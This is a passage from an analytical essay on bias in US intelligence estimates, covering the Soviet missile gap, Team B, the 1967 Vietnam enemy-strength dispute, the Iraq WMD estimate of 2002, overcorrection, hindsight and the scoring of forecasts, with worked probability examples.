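A reward for alarm could produce this ordering even if nobody lied. An Air Force officer who overestimated Soviet missiles did his service no harm and might help it get more bombers and missiles. If he applied the quantile rule to his service's losses instead of the country's, o would be zero and u/(u + o) would be one, so his best figure would be the highest he could defend. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so an overestimate of Soviet missiles hurt them and gave them a reason to choose a lower quantile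 of the same range.

Kaplan gives some evidence that the Air Force looked at the Soviet threat with its budget in mind. When outside strategists warned that Soviet missiles could destroy American bombers on the ground, the Air Force adopted their proposals to spread the bombers among more bases and keep some in the air. These measures helped justify buying more aircraft. It resisted their proposal to put bombers in underground shelters, arguing that the shelters would cost too much and might not protect the planes from radiation. Because this evidence concerns the Air Force's use of a warning, it only suggests how the service arrived at its missile figures.

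Two facts suggest that budget interests were not the whole explanation. State Department intelligence, which did not buy missiles, gave higher figures than the CIA. The Army and Navy, which stood to gain from a low figure, also usually forecast too many Soviet missiles. In 1960 they forecast 200 for mid-1963, and in 1961 they forecast 100 to 200 for the same date. The actual number was 91. All the agencies had assumed that the Soviets would widely deploy their first ICBM.

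The Air Force also had a doctrine that led to high numbers. In the 1960 estimate, its intelligence chief argued from Soviet doctrine, history and behavior that Moscow wanted enough superiority to force its will on the United States or destroy it as a world power. An officer who sincerely believed this would have forecast a large Soviet force regardless of the effect on his budget. The Navy's low missile figures were closer to the truth, but they may have come partly from contempt for Soviet ability. According to Kaplan, the head of Navy intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb, and the Navy habitually put their stock of bomb material at about a fifth of other agencies' estimates.

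Because the evidence was thin, all these leanings could influence the estimates. In August 1960, the estimators admitted that they had identified no operational launch site and no troops training to use ICBMs. They had tried to calculate how many missiles the Soviets would need to attack American bomber bases, but small changes in the assumptions altered the answer too much for it to be useful.

The agencies also disagreed about what the lack of evidence meant. The Soviets stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959. CIA, Army and Navy analysts took this as a sign of technical trouble, while Air Force analysts thought the missile already worked and the Soviets were deploying it. In the spring of 1960 an interagency group examined about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed one, the known test range, and rated four others as possible. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated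 from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, a workforce the Soviets could hardly have hidden completely. The Army's intelligence chief complained that his colleagues were dismissing negative evidence as insufficient and overestimating as a result.

He was right, though other analysts could reasonably reply that US planes had photographed only part of the country. In August 1960 the first successful American spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights over it. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, reported in 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing. That September the agencies, with only the Air Force dissenting, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers and said it would not grow markedly in the next few months.

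Since better evidence removed most of the disagreement, thin evidence was probably a necessary cause of it. But thin evidence can't explain why the Air Force kept giving the highest figure. Doctrine and budgets can both explain that, but since both pushed the Air Force toward higher estimates, its figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

### Team B

In the 1970s critics complained that the estimates were too low. The NIEs of the 1960s had predicted too few Soviet missiles, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought the newer ones still understated the threat. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the board's chairman wrote to President Ford in August 1975 to propose a competing analysis. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, resisted,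 but his successor, George Bush, agreed, and in 1976 three outside groups studied the agencies' data. Two worked on technical questions. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives, and "Team B" usually refers to this group.

The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states that Team B was instructed to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the NIEs implied. The organizers had deliberately picked people who already took a more somber view than the agencies did. Someone can make a good case for an unlikely conclusion, so even a perfect answer to the team's question would not have shown which Soviet aims were most likely.

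Team B mainly accused the CIA and the other agencies of mirror imaging. Satellites and listening posts could show what weapons the Soviets had but not why they wanted them, and the team believed the estimators had inferred Soviet aims from American values. Americans generally thought of nuclear war as mutual suicide, and the team argued that this had led the estimators to assume Soviet leaders wanted missiles only to deter an attack. According to the team, Soviet leaders were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

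The general warning was sound, and Heuer later gave analysts similar advice. But Soviet leaders could think differently from Americans without expecting to win a nuclear war. Team B pointed to civil defense and to more than 700 military facilities that the Soviets had hardened against nuclear attack, but a government that feared an attack might take the same precautions. Team B also saw no reason why Soviet civil defense, if current efforts continued, would not keep casualties at an acceptable level. CIA studies soon afterward estimated that an American attack would immediately kill about 15 million people if the Soviets had both evacuated their cities and sheltered the population, and 85 million if they had prepared little or not at all.

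Garthoff judges that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the NIE proved wrong. The team forecast 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the Soviets had 235. It overestimated the Backfire's range and the accuracy of two ICBMs, and it expected a mobile missile defense system that the Soviets never fielded. It saw no sign that the civilian economy would limit spending on strategic forces, but the Soviets had recently slowed the growth of their military budget. Official estimators made some of the same mistakes. They put that growth at 4 to 5 percent a year until 1982, when CIA analysts found that it had been about 2 percent since 1976. From 1978 to 1985, even the official estimators' lowest forecasts of Soviet missile warheads were too high.

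Team B also found it ominous that US intelligence had no evidence that the Soviets were developing a way to detect submarines without sound. Suppose an analyst gives such a program a 50 percent chance of existing, and thinks her agency has a 40 percent chance of detecting it if it does. If the agency finds nothing, she should lower her estimate to 0.30/0.80, or 37.5 percent. If the chance of detection is only 2 percent, she should lower it to 49.5 percent. A failed search may barely change her estimate, but it shouldn't raise it unless she has some separate reason to expect the agency to find nothing when a program is real. The team could still fairly say that the agencies were too confident in ruling out a Soviet success. It added that the consequences for American security could be profound if the agencies were wrong, which was a reason to plan for the danger but not to think it more likely.

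### The case for Team B

Two senators defended Team B in separate statements attached to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence report. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that an inquiry into why the NIEs had gone wrong should use people who disagreed with them, just as a similar inquiry in 1962 might have used skeptics of the missile gap. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had examined both sides' procedures without asking whose estimate was right. He said nobody could judge the quality of an estimate without judging its accuracy. Both senators pointed out that for about ten years the NIEs had misjudged the Soviet buildup.

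The case for an outside challenge was strong. The committee agreed that the idea was legitimate and found that the two technical groups had contributed constructively. It faulted the group on objectives because that group's one-sided membership had decided the outcome in advance. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise camouflage for political pressure. He saw value in worst-case analysis, but thought the NIE should give the director's best judgment of what was likely to happen.

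Team B was also right that the agencies had underestimated what Soviet forces cost. New evidence had shown that the Soviet military budget for 1970 was double the American estimate, and the agencies had accepted the correction. Team B took the higher figure as proof that the military had first claim on Soviet resources. But it also meant that the same forces were a heavier burden, which could have been a reason to expect Soviet leaders to slow down.

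The team's defenders still credit it with lasting influence. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) says that the report changed how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat, and that mirror imaging and the other faults it identified still distort US assessments. Garthoff thinks the direct effect was small. Some CIA statements about Soviet aims became more cautious, but he says that when later weapons estimates moved toward the team's views, it was because of new evidence. For example, the agencies raised their estimates of missile accuracy after Soviet tests in 1977 and 1978 went better than expected, though the higher estimates also turned out to be wrong.

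*Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, a retrospective written ten years after the exercise, recalls an American official who said that failing to prepare for victory would be grounds for impeaching someone in his job. It treats the remark as a sign that American strategy had moved away from mutual destruction. The remark also weakens Team B's inference, because a Soviet official, like an American one, could prepare to win a war without wanting one.

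### When the rival reacts

Garthoff objects to the usual argument for worst-case figures, which assumes that the rival's force will be the same size whatever the planner does. He points out that Soviet programs were partly reactions to American ones. If the United States built more weapons because of an overestimate, the Soviets might build more in return, and the estimate would have increased the threat it was meant to measure.

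The quantile rule can include this effect. Keep the cost of an underestimate at nine and of an overestimate at one. Suppose that whenever the planner raises her figure by four missiles and builds to match, the rival adds one, and that each added missile does her three units of harm even if she has planned for it. Raising the figure by four then improves her position by only three. The change saves her 27 if she would otherwise have planned for too few missiles, wastes 3 if she would not, and does 3 units of harm in both cases. If p is the chance that her figure covers the rival's whole force, including the reaction, the two sides balance when

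27 × (1 − p) = 3 × p + 3

which gives p = 0.8. Her best figure has fallen from the 90th percentile to the 80th. If the rival adds two missiles for every four, it falls to the 60th. A rival that gave up when it saw itself falling behind would have the opposite effect and make a high figure more worthwhile, so a planner has to judge which reaction is likelier.

After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States responded to the missile gap by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once, according to Bird and Bird, and by 1961 it was ahead in ICBMs. It added 1,060 long-range missiles and bombers from 1963 to 1967, and the Soviets added 1,050 over the next five years. The sequence fits Garthoff's objection but doesn't prove it, since Soviet leaders had other reasons to want parity and Team B thought Soviet programs owed little to American ones. If the Soviets were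 reacting even in part, the overestimates of the 1950s helped produce the buildup that later critics cited as evidence that American estimates were too low.

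## Rewards for reassurance, and overcorrection

The critics who thought US agencies had been complacent about Soviet missiles were right about one period, 1963 to 1968, when the agencies repeatedly forecast fewer ICBMs than the Soviets went on to build. If a military service's interest in its budget can raise its estimates, other interests might have lowered these forecasts.

A reward for reassurance is any money, standing, access or safety from blame that an estimator gains by giving a low estimate. A government may offer one when it wants a policy to look successful. Supporters of an arms treaty may favor analysts who say the rival would be content with limits. An agency blamed for the last false alarm may also prefer low estimates, because another would embarrass it again.

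### Enemy numbers in Vietnam

In 1967 the American military command in Vietnam left unusually clear evidence of such a reward. According to the CIA history *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, several of the agency's analysts thought the communist forces in South Vietnam numbered about 500,000, including part-time guerrillas and village militia. The command insisted on a figure below 300,000. In August its deputy commander, General Creighton Abrams, cabled that counting the militia would raise the total to between 420,000 and 431,000. He wrote that the command had been "projecting an image of success" and warned that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from the higher number. He wanted the militia left out of the coming national estimate.

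In September George Carver of the CIA took a team to Saigon to settle the matter. He cabled that the commander, General William Westmoreland, had apparently, in effect, ordered that the total not exceed 300,000. The colonel in charge of counting enemy forces had already told a CIA analyst, George Allen, that he privately agreed with the figure of 500,000. Another officer, who had defended the ceiling, admitted to Allen years later that he had never believed it. Allen took part in the dispute, so his recollections deserve some caution, but the cables were written at the time.

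Carver conceded after three days. The agencies agreed on 249,000 troops and 85,000 political workers, with no number for the militia. In the finished estimate, the CIA (1967) explained that the militia groups did not belong in the military total because they were not offensive forces, though some of their members were among the communists' military losses. The command was predicting that enemy losses would soon exceed replacements. Leaving out the militia made this claim of progress look stronger, because the command could count dead militiamen as losses without having counted them as troops.

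Honest analysts could disagree about how many part-time fighters there were. Sam Adams, the CIA analyst who pushed hardest for a higher figure, put the total at 600,000, but according to a later CIA paper, most of his colleagues thought he needed to do more research before challenging the command. Still, choosing a ceiling for its effect on the press would have been a bad way to make an estimate, even if the true number had been below it.

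### The missile forecasts of 1963 to 1968

Garthoff compares the low missile forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had:

| Date of estimate | Launchers expected | Expected by | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 | 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 | mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 | mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 | mid-1975 | 1,601 |
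| October 1966 | 800–1,200 | mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Without the 1972 arms agreement, which stopped the force from growing, the errors for 1975 and 1976 might have been larger. Forecasts one or two years ahead were accurate throughout, because analysts could find the launchers that existed or were under construction. But in 1964 they had to guess about most of the launchers that would exist in 1970.

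They explained their guess in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1964), the published text of that October's NIE. The Soviets had about 200 launchers, and construction had paused between generations of missiles. ICBMs had to compete for money with other weapons, the space program and the civilian economy. Since better missiles were on the way, Moscow had little reason to mass-produce the current ones. The estimators thought several hundred launchers would be enough to deter an attack. They also thought Soviet leaders knew that the United States would detect any attempt to match its forces and would build more in response.

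The estimators expected as many as 700 launchers only if the Soviets began rapidly deploying a small new ICBM in about 1967. The Soviets did deploy a small missile, the SS-11, and eventually had 1,030 launchers for it. The estimators had foreseen this possibility but badly underestimated its scale.

Part of the growth came from the regional priorities that American analysts had trouble understanding. The Soviets eventually assigned about 310 of the SS-11 launchers to targets around their own borders, but only 80 of the 1,371 launchers counted in 1970 had that role. The other 1,291 still far exceeded the forecast.

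### Wohlstetter's critique

In a 1974 Foreign Policy article, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter used these forecasts to attack the belief that Americans habitually exaggerated the Soviet threat. He compared the predictions defense secretaries had given Congress since the early 1960s with the forces the Soviets later built, and found that even the high predictions had usually been too low. He concluded that an arms race driven by American overestimates was largely a myth.

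Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed that the term "arms race" could mislead, but thought the general belief in a race was reasonable because each country saw the other as its main adversary and followed the other's weapons programs with almost desperate attention.

Wohlstetter's choice of dates also matters, because his comparison began just as the missile gap was ending. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, the agencies underestimated Soviet launchers in the 1960s by about as many as they had overestimated them before, but the later error was a much smaller share of the force. The top forecast made in 1957 for mid-1961 was 125 times the true number, or 496 launchers too high. The top forecast made in 1964 for mid-1970 was about half the true number, or 671 launchers too low.

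The choice of weapon also matters, because the same agencies did not play down every Soviet program. In the late 1960s they suggested that the Soviets might deploy up to 7,000 launchers for missile defense. In 1972 the Soviets signed a treaty restricting such defenses, and a 1974 protocol limited each side to 100 launchers, so nobody can know how many the Soviets would have built without the treaty.

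Wohlstetter was right about ICBMs, and his evidence disproves the claim that US agencies always overestimated Soviet forces. But the overestimates of the 1950s may still have done harm by helping to provoke the Soviet expansion that he accused the agencies of missing.

### Why the forecasts were low

A low forecast of Soviet forces suited some people in Washington. The United States stopped adding missiles and bombers to its long-range force in 1967, a decision that was easier to defend if the Soviets were not trying to catch up. Team B later accused the CIA's civilian analysts of toning down estimates out of rivalry with the military services.

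The Air Force's dissent is strong evidence against the idea that rewards for reassurance caused the underestimates. Its intelligence chief had more to gain from alarm than anyone, yet in 1964 he forecast only 600 to 900 launchers for mid-1970. Even his highest figure was 471 too low. He put the existing force at about 240 launchers, including a 10 percent allowance for ones nobody had found, when the Soviets had about 209. A reward for reassurance can hardly explain why he underestimated the future force while still overestimating the current one.

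The timing also doesn't fit the idea that a treaty's supporters kept the forecasts low. The forecasts were lowest in 1964 and 1965. By the time Soviet and American negotiators began talks on limiting missiles in 1969, the agencies expected at least 1,300 launchers. Garthoff also describes no ceiling on the missile estimates like the one imposed in Saigon.

The agencies remembered the missile gap. In November 1968 someone at the CIA was still drafting a defense of the old estimates. The draft, *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), argued that the estimates had contributed to the crisis without causing it. Time's *Arms Control Another Missile Gap* also recalled the episode, treating a warning that Soviet warheads might come to outnumber American ones as an updated version of the worry of 1960. An analyst who expected a new warning to be received this way might well have hesitated to give one.

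But neither document shows that anyone lowered a forecast for this reason. The agencies' forecasts were still somewhat too high in July 1962, ten months after the agencies had abandoned the idea of a missile gap. If blame had made estimators cautious, the Air Force should have become the most cautious, because it had been the most wrong, but it still gave the highest forecast.

There is much better evidence of what the estimators assumed about Soviet aims, because they wrote it down. In November 1961 they suggested that several hundred ICBMs would meet Soviet needs. In 1964 they said that Moscow did not aim to match the United States in numbers of long-range weapons, and they repeated this for four years. In 1965 they explicitly based their forecast on a Soviet wish for "a satisfactory deterrent." The Air Force's intelligence chief partly agreed. In a dissent printed in the Office of the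 Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, he accepted that the Soviets would keep to the idea of a deterrent force while they were behind, though he thought they might already be working toward superiority.

The forecasts rose as analysts credited Moscow with larger aims. In 1966 they added two, limiting damage in a war and supporting Soviet foreign policy. By October 1968, the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Strategic Attack Forces* listed overcoming the American lead among the main Soviet objectives. The analysts probably inferred some of these aims after the fact, because new launchers kept appearing and had to be explained.

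Garthoff finds the assumption hard to understand because the United States, which also wanted mainly to deter an attack, had decided that it needed more than 1,000 ICBMs. The error was not mirror imaging, since an analyst who assumed that the Soviets would want as many would have come closer to the truth.

A change of leadership excuses some of the error. Nikita Khrushchev had held military spending fairly steady by cutting conventional forces to pay for missiles. His successors expanded both, and the CIA history attributes the low forecasts to a failure to see how much they would sacrifice to match American missiles. The 1964 estimate is dated October 8, the week before Khrushchev fell from power. The change doesn't excuse the estimates of 1965 and 1966, which were written after his fall was known.

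The assumption about a modest deterrent therefore explains most of the error. The memory of the missile gap may have made that assumption more attractive, but there is little evidence for this, and even less that anyone was rewarded for reassurance.

### Overcorrection

Overcorrection is an error in one direction caused by the effort to avoid repeating an error in the other. Suppose an analyst forecasts that a rival country will build 60 missiles, and it builds 100. She missed 10 of the extra 40 because she habitually undercounts, and 30 because of a crash program that will not recur. Next time she should raise her forecast by 10. If she raises it by 40, she will be 30 too high on average.

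An analyst might overcorrect to protect herself from blame, or because a painful mistake makes another like it seem more likely than it is. In the essay introduced by Bruce, Jack Davis separates biases driven by worldview or political preference from those that arise in ordinary information processing. Either kind can lead to overcorrection, so an honest analyst with nothing to gain may still overcorrect.

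### Iraq in 2002

The WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported in 2005 that US agencies' discovery in 1991 of how much they had missed in Iraq strongly influenced their later estimates. In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and, if left unchecked, would probably have a weapon within the decade, though not before 2007 to 2009. They also thought it probably had chemical weapons, perhaps as much as 500 tons. After the 2003 US invasion, investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991, and they found no large chemical stocks.

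The surprise of 1991 did not immediately make the agencies overestimate what Iraq was doing. In 1997 they wrote that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce the material for a bomb, but that they had no firm evidence it had restarted its nuclear program. In December 2000 they still saw no major steps toward doing so. If analysts had raised every estimate because of 1991, they would have been more alarmed by then.

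The memory seems to have mattered more once analysts had ambiguous evidence to interpret. In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for uranium centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Everyone agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and many analysts took this as evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, confusing a possible use with an actual one much as other estimators had confused capacity with output.

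The National Intelligence Council, which oversees NIEs, later said that analysts in 2002 worried they might be facing another surprise like the one in 1991. The commission found that the analysts had started requiring proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. Because Iraq had deceived them before, some treated contrary evidence as a sign of further deception. After 1991 they had good reason to doubt that they could detect a hidden program, but they had no better reason than Team B to treat a failed search as evidence that one existed.

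Other causes contributed. Nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Analysts with no memory of 1991 could also have believed him, but the commission says CIA analysts relied on him so heavily because his stories fitted what they already thought.

Political pressure is the main rival explanation. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the shift between earlier assessments and the 2002 NIE suggested, but did not prove, that policymakers had begun to unduly influence the agencies. The commission found no evidence of such pressure, and analysts uniformly denied changing a judgment because of it. Their denials are some evidence, but people don't always notice what influences them. The Arms Control Association noted that the commission did not examine how policymakers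 used the intelligence.

Overcorrection was a likely cause of the nuclear error, but it was not inevitable. The State Department's intelligence bureau had experienced the same surprise in 1991, yet it dissented in 2002. The Department of Energy rejected the centrifuge theory, though it still concluded from other evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program.

### Overcorrection and chance

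An overestimate that follows an underestimate is weak evidence of overcorrection by itself. If each estimate were equally likely to be too high or too low regardless of the last one, half of all errors would still be followed by one in the opposite direction. A fairer test uses every estimate in a series, not just selected reversals. The longer-range ICBM forecasts were too high from 1957 to 1962 and too low from 1963 to 1968, so the direction of the error changed only once in about a dozen estimates. That pattern looks more like the result of two persistent assumptions than of repeated overcorrection or independent errors.

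The most direct evidence of overcorrection would be a document, written at the time, in which an analyst cites the earlier mistake as a reason for choosing a figure or accepting weaker proof. The National Intelligence Council's remark about Iraq comes close, but it was made afterward. Garthoff cites no such statement for the missile forecasts of the 1960s.

Investigators can also compare how analysts treated similar evidence before and after the mistake. Suppose that before 1991 analysts saw Iraq buy a part with both nuclear and ordinary uses and judged the purchase inconclusive. If they judged a similar purchase compelling in 2002, with nothing else to explain the difference, their standard of proof had fallen. A surprise may justify some lowering, so investigators would also have to show that the standard fell further than the surprise warranted.

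A comparison between agencies would be stronger still. If overcorrection is at work, agencies blamed for the first error should move further in the opposite direction than agencies that avoided it, even when both see the same evidence. Iraq does not allow this comparison, because no intelligence organization had foreseen the extent of its program before 1991. The missile gap does, because the Army and Navy had been much closer to the truth than the Air Force. But by 1964 the Army and Navy had joined the main forecast while the Air Force stayed above it, the opposite of what overcorrection predicts.

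Garthoff sees a clearer link between the low forecasts of the 1960s and the alarm that followed. He writes that the underestimates heightened concern about Soviet forces, led the agencies to reconsider Soviet aims and affected their later estimates. He says this resulted in a "second missile gap" alarm in the 1970s and early 1980s. The Soviets were also improving their missiles in those years, which would have worried analysts even if the earlier forecasts had been right.

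## Bias as an explanation: hindsight, forecast records and remedies

The American estimates of Soviet bombs, bombers and missiles are famous largely because so many of them were wrong. They are therefore weak evidence that mirror imaging or institutional rewards cause misjudgments, since the same habits may be just as common in estimates that proved right. Suppose analysts mirror-image in 60 of every 100 estimates, and one estimate in five is wrong with or without mirror imaging. A historian who studies only the 20 wrong estimates will find mirror imaging in 12 of them and may well blame it for the errors. But it would also be present in 48 of the 80 correct estimates, the same 60 percent.

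Mirror imaging also occurs in accurate estimates. American estimators relied heavily on US missile experience when they forecast that the first Soviet ICBMs would be ready in 1960 or 1961, and they were nearly right.

Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, admits this weakness in his own two cases, the American failures to foresee the Iranian revolution of 1979 and to see that Iraq had no active weapons programs in 2002. He thinks comparisons within a case can partly make up for it. The State Department's dissent on Iraq allows such a comparison, because its analysts had also been surprised in 1991.

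Some kinds of error also attract more attention than others. In the essay introduced by Bruce, Jack Davis observes that the public hears little about analysts who failed to predict good news, such as the collapse of the East German regime. A correct warning can even be recorded as a false alarm if the attacker calls off the attack because he has lost surprise.

### Hindsight

Spellman (2011), in *Individual Reasoning*, describes experiments in which people read about the events leading up to an obscure battle between British and Gurkha forces. Researchers told some that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had, then asked everyone to ignore this and judge how likely each outcome had been. People tended to judge the outcome they had been told about as more likely.

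The order for calcium from Bitterfeld looks like an obvious clue to someone who knows that the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949. But analysts who relied on the calcium alone would have overstated the Soviet program of 1949. Analysts at the time also had reports of delays and shortages, which have since been forgotten because they didn't fit what happened.

Jervis suggests asking whether investigators would have written the same report if the estimate had turned out to be right. He thinks those who ran the official inquiries into Iraq plainly would not have. He is hardest on the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which he says almost always treated the inferences that proved correct as the reasonable ones. The inquiries still identified some bad reasoning. Analysts treated Iraqi denials as support for their theory about the aluminum tubes, which would have been a mistake even if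 Iraq had been building centrifuges.

### A charge that fits almost any error

A critic can call almost any high estimate worst-case thinking, and almost any low one mirror imaging, by saying that the analyst expected the rival to be as slow or as restrained as her own country. Houghton accused General Groves of mirror imaging, even though Groves's forecast of up to 20 years was several times longer than the American program had taken. Team B made the same charge against estimators, even though they had assumed that Moscow would be content with far fewer missiles than the United States had.

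Signs of mirror imaging in an error are weak evidence that mirror imaging caused it if a critic would find those signs in nearly any error. Suppose a critic would find them in 90 percent of the errors that mirror imaging caused and in 80 percent of the errors it didn't cause. If he assumes at first that mirror imaging caused half of all such errors, finding the signs in a particular error should raise his estimate of the probability that mirror imaging caused it from 50 percent to only 0.45/0.85, or about 53 percent.

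Davis thinks veteran analysts are justified in resenting the charge of mirror imaging. Many of those who tried to judge Khrushchev's intentions before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had spent years studying how Soviet leaders behaved. Sherman Kent, who ran the Office of National Estimates at the time, said they had missed the decision to put missiles in Cuba because they could not believe Khrushchev would make such a mistake. That could equally describe people who were thinking like Americans or people who understood Soviet interests well and didn't expect Khrushchev to misjudge them. Davis also warned that even specialists mirror-image, so he thinks the charge is sometimes right.

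### Wrong estimates without bad reasoning

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) argued that some intelligence failures are inevitable because the evidence is ambiguous and reforms decay. He blamed the major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and much less on analysts who overlooked data. He also thought most proposed remedies were impractical or created new problems as they solved old ones.

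In one of his examples, the Israeli command thought an Arab attack more likely in May 1973 than it did that October. No attack came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with the intelligence officers he had challenged. He could no longer argue effectively against them in October, when he was right and war broke out.

Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws from Betts's work the paradox that major failures keep happening even though accurate signals are always available beforehand. This is less paradoxical than it sounds, because analysts also receive signals of many attacks that never come. Finding an accurate signal in the files afterward therefore doesn't prove that anyone should have acted on it.

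Jervis found real errors in the analysis of both Iran and Iraq, but concludes that better analysis would have made the judgments less certain without fundamentally changing them. On Iraq, he says the evidence was good enough to convict Saddam Hussein in a civil suit but not in a criminal trial. Analysts overestimated how many independent sources they had and gave too little weight to searches that found nothing. Correcting both faults might have lowered their confidence that Iraq had banned weapons, say from 95 percent to 70 percent, but their conclusion would still have been wrong.

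Jervis was a CIA consultant, and his conclusion is kinder to the agency than most, but his logic holds regardless. A bias can be real without being the reason an estimate was wrong. To show that it was the reason, a critic has to ask whether the estimate would have changed without it. The forecast of the first Soviet bomb would hardly have improved without the American timetable, but the predicted date could have been years earlier if analysts hadn't believed in a uranium shortage.

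### The Canadian forecast record

Scoring every forecast analysts made in some period is a fairer test of them than listing their failures. Agencies rarely score forecasts this way, and Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most therefore don't know what biases they have.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts' reports from March 2005 to December 2011 contained 3,881 judgments, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. In the internal versions, the analysts had attached a numerical probability to 1,943 of these. Two experts from outside the analysts' division checked the outcomes. After dropping forecasts that were too vague to score and a few others, the researchers had 1,514 left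 to analyze.

The analysts put the probability on the correct side of 50 percent in 94 percent of these forecasts. The researchers also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (one if the event happened, zero if it didn't), so lower scores are better. The analysts scored 0.074, while someone who gave every event the same probability, equal to the overall share that happened, would have scored 0.240. When the researchers counted the vague outcomes as partly right or unknown, the analysts' score rose only to 0.090.

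The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency was 12.7 percentage points. Replacing each probability with a more extreme one, such as 75 percent with 90 percent, would have reduced the gap to 4.6 points. The analysts were most underconfident on hard and important questions, where one might have expected worst-case thinking to produce bold warnings.

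These results count against the idea that intelligence analysts are generally poor forecasters, but they are less informative about secret weapons programs. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, note that 96 percent of the forecasts were for less than a year ahead. Political experts did much worse in Tetlock's earlier study, where the forecasts were often for five years ahead or more. Similarly, American forecasts of Soviet missiles in the 1960s were accurate one or two years ahead but far too low beyond that.

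Tetlock and Mellers also object that the coders rated each question's difficulty after the outcome was known, so even the "harder" questions may have been easy. Mandel and Barnes partly answered this in a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, which scored 2,013 forecasts and found analysts no worse on the key judgments of their reports than on other judgments.

The rarity of secret programs is a harder problem to solve. If one of the 1,514 forecasts had given no chance to a hidden bomb program that was later discovered, the error would have raised the average score by less than 0.001. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950, told worried colleagues every year that there would be no war, and said he had been wrong only twice. If a program stays hidden, nobody can score the forecast.

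The Canadian figures also cannot show whether the analysts leaned toward alarm. The average probability they gave almost exactly matched the share of forecasts that came true, but some forecasts said that something would happen and others said that it would not. An analyst who exaggerated every threat would have been too sure of some statements and too doubtful of others, and these errors could have cancelled out in the average.

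### Identifying a bias

Chance produces errors in both directions, while a bias pushes estimates one way. But a run of errors in one direction isn't enough to convict an agency, because misleading evidence would push every agency the same way. It helps to divide an agency's error into parts:

error = the agency's own lean + the error shared by all agencies + chance

If two agencies estimate the same thing from the same evidence, subtracting one agency's error from the other's removes the error they share and leaves the difference between their biases, plus chance. The table shows this for forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers, using the midpoint of each range.

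| | June 1961, for mid-1963 | October 1964, for mid-1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | 225 | 550 |
| Air Force forecast | 550 | 750 |
| Actual launchers | 91 | 1,371 |
| Error of main forecast | +134 | −821 |
| Error of Air Force forecast | +459 | −621 |
| Air Force minus main forecast | +325 | +200 |

The agencies' forecasts were too high in 1961 and too low in 1964, but the Air Force's was above the others both times. Two forecasts alone would be too few to show that it leaned toward high figures, but it was also highest in 1960, which makes the evidence good. The lean made its forecast much worse in 1961 and somewhat better in 1964, because a biased estimator can be closer to the truth than an unbiased one when the others err in the opposite direction.

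The comparison can't reveal an assumption that all the agencies share. If every American analyst mirror-imaged, they would all make the same error, and only a foreign estimator with the same evidence could expose it. Jervis (2017) found in *The mother of all post-mortems* that British and American intelligence made very similar errors on Iraq, though the British worried less about a nuclear program. This weakens explanations that depend on something peculiar to Washington but doesn't rule them out, because the two countries were close allies whose agencies exchanged intelligence and faced leaders with similar views.

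Even when estimates clearly lean in one direction, the lean doesn't identify its cause. If budgets caused the Air Force's lean, its estimates should have fallen once high figures no longer helped it buy anything. Mirror imaging should produce errors that follow the estimator's own priorities, as when Americans forecast too many Soviet tankers and too few regional missiles. An analyst who confuses capacity with output should overestimate whenever a plant is partly idle, whether or not the result benefits her employer. Documents such as General Abrams's cable about the image of success in Vietnam can settle the question faster.

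### Trials of structured techniques

Intelligence agencies have tried to reduce bias by giving analysts fixed procedures. The best-known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Heuer promoted. The analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. ACH is meant to stop her from collecting support for the answer she already prefers.

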